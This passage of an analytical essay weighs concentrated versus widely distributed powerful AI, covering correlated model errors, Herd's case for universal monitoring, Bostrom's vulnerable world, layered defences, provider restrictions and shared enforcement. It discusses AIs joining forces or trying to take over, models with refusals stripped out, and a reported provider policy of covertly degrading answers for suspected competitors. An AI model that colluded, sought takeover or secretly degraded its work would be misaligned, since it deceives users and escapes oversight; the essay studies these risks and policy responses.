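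Using models from different companies may not make their mistakes much more varied. On the set of 14,042 questions, Kim and colleagues calculated that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than equally accurate models from different companies. In the larger collection of 349 models, the difference was about 7 points. Models from Google and the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them.

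A vote among several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Diverse models may therefore be more useful for flagging possible errors than for voting on answers. If a hospital's main AI recommends a drug and a different one objects, a doctor can investigate. This is close to Drexler's idea that one honest critic can expose a lie. Investigating would take a lot of the doctor's time, because the objections will often be wrong, and this approach wouldn't catch mistakes that all the models make.

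Developers could also deliberately make models different. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies ways to train a group of models so that they rarely all fail on the same case, instead of only making each one as accurate as possible. Changing the instructions may also help. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for more original metaphors, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers too unclear to classify, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise. Testing whether models have different goals would be much harder, and goals matter more than metaphors for whether AIs would join forces.

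Differences in goals would make it harder for AIs to act as one agent, but would also give them reasons for conflict. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* accepts that a world of many AIs might be unstable, because some could keep trying to take over, and that each could act in its own interest in ways that leave everyone worse off. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from several organisations interact, conflicting incentives can cause failures that no single organisation can prevent.

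Diversity also makes it more likely that at least one AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. The safe AIs might contain a dangerous one if they noticed it early and defence was about as easy as attack. If attack is much easier, somebody would have to find and stop the dangerous AI before it acted, which would mean watching every AI.

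## Does making powerful AI safe to distribute require a central enforcer?

Making powerful AI safe to distribute would require an organisation that could watch every AI and stop any of them, and such an organisation would be hard for anyone to resist. This is Herd's main objection to wide distribution in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. Herd argues that giving everyone powerful AI is either disastrous or, once somebody has made it safe, no longer spreads power.

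### From universal AI to universal monitoring

Herd's argument has five steps:

1. Advanced enough AI can invent new weapons and build better AI. A firearm gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but this kind of AI is more like a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon.
2. If most people have such AI, at least one of them will probably be vicious enough to cause a catastrophe with it.
3. Defenders can't count on blocking every attack, because they would need a defence against every kind of weapon, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet.
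4. They would therefore have to stop people from making the weapons. As factories and computers get smaller and spread underground, underwater and into space, this means watching more places in more detail.
5. Whoever runs the monitoring and acts on it holds the power that distribution was meant to spread.

The third step is more demanding than it may look. If AI makes ten new kinds of weapon possible, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding an adequate defence against each, the chance that they find all ten is only about 35%.

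Herd applies the argument only to AI that could take over the world, create superweapons, or quickly build other AI that could. He thinks today's open-weight models probably make the world safer, and he would like wide distribution of AI to continue up to the point of existential danger. But nobody can recall a published model, so somebody would have to recognise that point before AI reached it.

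He adds that the first person to defect may win everything, and compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Someone who seizes absolute power doesn't have to worry about a second round, unlike someone who cheats a neighbour and usually has to keep living next door to them.

The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma seems too pessimistic about most people. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking even if it knows the other won't. But if, as Herd says, extra wealth would mean little to people with a superintelligence, most of them would have little reason to attack unless they feared that someone else was about to attack. Reliable inspections could ease that fear, but this wouldn't deter anyone who simply wanted to rule. The first attacker would also need a very large lead in capability to defeat everyone else.

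### A billion holders

Imagine that a billion people have AI that could help them cause a global catastrophe, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. That makes about 1,000 attempts a year. If defenders stop each attempt with probability s, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − s¹⁰⁰⁰

| Share of attempts that defenders stop | Successful attempts expected per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
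|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Almost certain |
| 99% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 1% |

Keeping the risk to 1% a year therefore means stopping about 99.999% of attempts. A 1% yearly risk still adds up to about 63% over a century, so even this may not be enough. To keep the risk to 1% over the whole century, defenders would have to stop all but one attempt in ten million.

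If only a thousand people had such AI, the same odds would produce one attempt every thousand years on average, so the risk would be about 0.1% a year even with no defence. This is a large part of the case for having few holders, but the estimate includes only attempts to destroy the world and omits the risk that the holders decide to rule it.

The figures depend on some doubtful assumptions, including that the attempts are independent. A defence might instead stop all of them or none. If there is a 1% chance that the defence has a hole anyone can use, and it otherwise works perfectly, the yearly risk is about 1% however many people try. Attackers may also copy one another, so one famous attempt could lead to hundreds more.

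Another assumption is that everyone is equally capable. Many people who wanted to destroy the world would lose interest, buy the wrong equipment, or give themselves away by telling a friend. If only one in a hundred could carry out a serious attempt, there would be ten serious attempts a year, and stopping 99.9% of them would be enough. But AI would help the other ninety-nine, and making difficult projects easy is one of the main reasons people want it.

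The example also treats the defence as fixed, but defenders and attackers could both learn from each failed attempt. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and a society that treated its unhappiest members better might have fewer attackers. The example is mostly useful for showing how quickly a tiny risk per person adds up across a billion people.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about technology in general. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

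His main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He asked what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. A government could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but someone would work out the secret or leak it, and people would soon be destroying cities for revenge, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

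On the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
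- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defined devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people could build a small atomic bomb after a year's work, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom expected civilisation to last only a few years if the same group could make a virus that kills billions after a single release.

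He thought reducing the number of people who want to destroy everything would do little good. One person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, and if any one of them could end civilisation, 4,000 would be almost as dangerous as 8,000. Because nobody knows how powerful a future weapon will be, he estimated that halving the number would cut this kind of risk by only 5–10%.

That left preventive policing and global governance. For policing, he described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts an officer if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He calculated that at $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. Policing doesn't help when the attackers are governments, which might attack if some new weapon made it safe to strike first. He thought the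 world would need an institution that could make any state comply to prevent that.

An institution like this would be close to a singleton, but Bostrom asked for something fairly narrow. The police would need to stop only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and the institution would need to settle only disputes that could devastate civilisation. He acknowledged that surveillance could help despots, and that a world government with a bad ideology might end political progress. He did not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

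Bostrom pointed out that an enforcement system would take years to build, while the warning of a black ball might come only days before the attack. Waiting for clear evidence, as most people would prefer, could therefore leave too little time to build the system. A state could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, but a later government could switch it on for its own purposes. Bostrom called this "turnkey totalitarianism".

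### Can defence keep up?

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it and debated Herd on this question, thinks a small group's ability to threaten the whole world depends on the world's defences, which improve too. In his examples, someone else's AI finds a cure for a virus made in a basement, a police drone shoots down an assassin's drone, and an intelligence agency's AI stops a cyberattack from a home computer. He expects bigger weapons to be even easier for governments to detect.

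He also doubts that weapons of mass destruction are getting easier to make. Only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons today, and powerful countries have always been able to kill huge numbers of people, as the Mongols did.

Faster defence could greatly reduce the harm from an outbreak. If one person catches a virus and infections double every three days, about a million people have it after 60 days. If AI helped defenders contain it in 15 days, only 32 people would have caught it. But someone also has to test a cure, make millions of doses and deliver them, and AI may speed up these steps much less than it speeds up designing the cure. The attacker needs only one batch of the virus and can release it in many cities at once.

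Slepnev accepted that somebody might invent a machine in a basement that could hold the world to ransom. He hoped that stronger AIs elsewhere would think of it first, and he was much more certain about the danger from a few unaccountable rulers. A reader of the debate objected that he was betting on defence to win against every such threat that individuals could ever obtain. Herd agreed that it would not be enough for defence to win in most areas.

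Slepnev counts the police and intelligence agencies among the defenders, and they would need stronger AI than the people they stop. Herd argues that anyone strong enough to prevent all superweapons could also use that strength to attack, and could probably defeat any opposition. On this view, Slepnev still relies on an enforcer, though he might reply that he has one in each country instead of one for the world.

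Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make defence easier through a programme called d/acc, short for decentralised and defensive acceleration. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024), a talk at an Ethereum conference, introduced a day of sessions on fields such as biological defence, decentralised AI, and ways of helping the public work out what is true. In an interview, he compared the goal to making the world less like the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered, and more like a land of mountains and rivers.

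Buterin (2025) agrees with part of Herd's argument. In *d/acc*, he criticised people who support decentralised AI but pay too little attention to defence. He argued that when attack is easier than defence, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody setting themselves up as its protector. Herd and Buterin mainly disagree about whether people can permanently change the balance between attack and defence.

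They might not need any single defence to be nearly perfect. Five independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts would together stop 99.999%, which is the figure the billion holders require. Against an engineered virus, the layers might be:

1. AI models refuse to design it.
2. Companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for.
3. Suppliers check who is buying the equipment.
4. Health agencies test sewage for new diseases, so that they can contain an outbreak early.
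5. Ultraviolet lamps and air filters slow the spread indoors.

Different organisations could run each layer, and none of them would rule anybody. This is probably the most promising answer to Herd, but the layers would have to fail independently. An AI that helped someone fool the DNA company might help them fool the equipment supplier too. If the attacker had an open-weight model with its refusals removed, the other four layers would let through one attempt in 10,000, ten times as many as all five would. Each kind of weapon would also need its own layers, since sewage tests don't help against a cyberattack.

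Herd thinks defensive acceleration might work for a while. But he objects that someone would have to develop a defence against every weapon in advance and at a realistic cost, which he finds less and less likely as technology improves. The weapons he mentions include viruses that target particular people, asteroid strikes, and blowing up the sun. Some of these may be impossible, and he doesn't claim to be an expert on weapons.

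Bostrom also recommended speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. But he warned that this would not be enough if attackers still had the advantage over defenders after technology had advanced as far as it could. Nobody knows whether any weapon would give attackers such a lasting advantage.

Building defences could also concentrate power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that powerful, aligned AI would be necessary to secure infrastructure, guard against rogue agents in real time and invent new protections, though he warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). If only a few companies could build AI good enough to do this, everyone else would depend on them for protection. OpenAI might then become the kind of protector that worries Buterin, even if it only wanted to help.

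### What providers already hold back

A weak version of central enforcement already exists. AI companies sell access to powerful models to almost anyone who can pay, but they limit what customers can do with them and may refuse to help with biological weapons or serious hacking. Anthropic, for example, uses software to monitor and restrict how people use its Claude Fable models. Companies can enforce these limits because the models stay on the companies' own computers.

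An AI's hacking ability is especially hard to restrict well, because the same ability that lets a criminal find a hole in a hospital's software also lets the hospital find and fix it. A provider that withholds this ability from everyone leaves the hospital exposed. If it offers the ability only to customers it trusts, it decides who can defend themselves with the best tools.

These limits don't work on open-weight models, because users can remove them. A developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove one dangerous ability without losing related useful ones. To restrict open-weight models, an enforcer would have to control which models people publish or what they run on their own computers. That would be much closer to the universal monitoring that Herd describes.

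In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Konwinski objects to letting a few companies decide who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make some answers worse when a customer seemed to be training a competing AI. Researchers objected to hidden changes in the model's behaviour, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski thinks Anthropic's deeper mistake was assuming that the decision was its to make.

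This case matters because the policy targeted competitors instead of terrorists. A provider that can recognise and hinder bomb-makers can use the same methods on people trying to replace it. Preventing threats to its own supremacy is the first of the two powers a singleton needs. Anthropic was still far from having that power, since its customers found out about the policy and it backed down.

Governments can also overrule the providers. Herd mentions a "government shutdown of Fable", without giving details, as a sign that states will not allow wide distribution of the most capable AI. But the shutdown did not keep Anthropic from the frontier. By early September, its newer Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on Artificial Analysis's index. A government that can interrupt one company's service has considerable power over that company, but it doesn't control what developers in other countries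 sell.

### Could many parties share the job?

Herd's last step assumes that a single group will run the monitoring, but each country could watch its own people, much as each has its own police. Bostrom's preventive policing requires no more than this. Such monitoring could be oppressive, and in some countries it certainly would be, but a world with 195 separate monitoring systems would not be a singleton.

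But one careless country could be enough to let a catastrophic attack through. If each of the 195 countries had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one did. The others would have good reason to pressure a country that refused to monitor its people, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy. If they could always force it to comply, they would together have much of the power of a world government.

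**Divided authority.** Another approach is a single system that no one party can use alone. Bostrom suggested that a surveillance system should need permission from several independent parties to operate, and that officials should see only the information they need. He also imagined showing anonymised recordings of suspicious behaviour to 100 random citizens and passing them to the authorities only if at least ten approved.

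A system might have five keyholders, each with an independent 10% chance of turning bad. If all five must agree to use it, there is a one in 100,000 chance that bad keyholders can abuse it, but a 41% chance that at least one can block it when it is needed. If any three can operate it, both chances are about 0.9%. Requiring a majority therefore seems better than giving everyone a veto. But five companies in one country might all obey the same president, and a coup could bring separate keys together. At one point during the Soviet coup of August 1991, the coup's leaders held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases.

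Dividing authority makes an enforcer safer but doesn't stop it from being a singleton. A world republic could split power among a parliament, courts and voters and still, as a whole, have both of Bostrom's powers. Five keyholders who could together overrule every state would also be a world government.

**Cryptographic verification.** Herd suggests that encryption might let people share the monitoring. AIs that anyone could verify would answer security questions and keep all other information private. For instance, an AI might examine a laboratory's records and report only whether anyone there was making a forbidden virus. The owner would not have to reveal trade secrets, and the inspectors would learn nothing they could use for blackmail.

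Encryption can limit what inspectors learn, but people would still have to choose the questions and act on the answers. If those people could also ask who was organising against them, a tyrant could use the system to suppress opposition. The world would also need to trust the AI itself, and checking its code would not be enough while nobody can reliably read a model's goals. A verification system that only reported to many governments would have no power to choose the questions or act on the answers.

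**Mutual deterrence** has mostly let nuclear powers do without an enforcer above them, because each could destroy the other even after being hit first. Neither side is a singleton, since each faces a threat it can't remove. Herd thinks deterrence could help during a transition and might allow the United States and China to develop advanced AI in parallel without sabotaging each other. He doesn't expect it to last as AI keeps inventing new weapons and people spread into space.

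Even the Cold War record of deterrence is disputed. John F. Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while some scholars think the risk of such a war was always very low. Deterrence also works only on attackers who want to survive and expect the victim to identify them. It might restrain a few governments but not a suicidal person who released a virus anonymously, so each government would still have to police its own people.

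States could agree by treaty to forbid certain kinds of AI and let inspectors check. The agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer worked well, and treaties have helped to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries. But after decades of effort, states have achieved only limited nuclear disarmament, although they all knew the danger. An AI treaty might be harder to verify, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training an AI to design weapons or to translate.

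A treaty that members can leave is not a singleton, but it could become one if they gave it the means to stop anyone from leaving. Bostrom considered a global institution that would keep its own nuclear weapons in case a state secretly rebuilt an arsenal. If no one else had nuclear weapons, the institution could probably also tax people and redraw borders, even if its founding treaty didn't allow it.

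Independent experts could serve as **outside evaluators**, testing a provider's models and publishing what they find. They would be safe because they would have no power to control anyone, but this would also make them weak. A company could refuse them access, ignore them or choose friendly ones, unless a government required it to cooperate.

Konwinski wants to give independent researchers the computing power and models to work at the frontier, in a research commons that universities, companies and the public would support. He argues that safety comes from many people finding and correcting mistakes. This would give more people access to dangerous AI, but far fewer than a billion. If each of 100,000 researchers had the same one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt in a given year, there would be one attempt every ten years on average, and defenders would need to stop about 90% of attempts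 to keep the risk to 1% a year. Researchers would be more capable than most attackers, but their institutions could screen them.

Shared enforcement could become a singleton without a ruler if it worked well enough. If nearly every state and company refused to trade with anyone who built a superweapon, and punished those who kept trading with the builder, joining them might be in everybody's interest. This resembles Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code. Such a singleton might be benign, since people could live almost as they liked and no dictator would have an army to misuse.

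But a code that covered only superweapons would not meet his definition, because states that disagreed about taxes and borders would not punish each other for setting their own taxes. An enforcer with overwhelming force of its own could extend its control to these matters without anyone's consent. An arrangement that relies on many separate parties to punish offenders would work only where those parties agreed.
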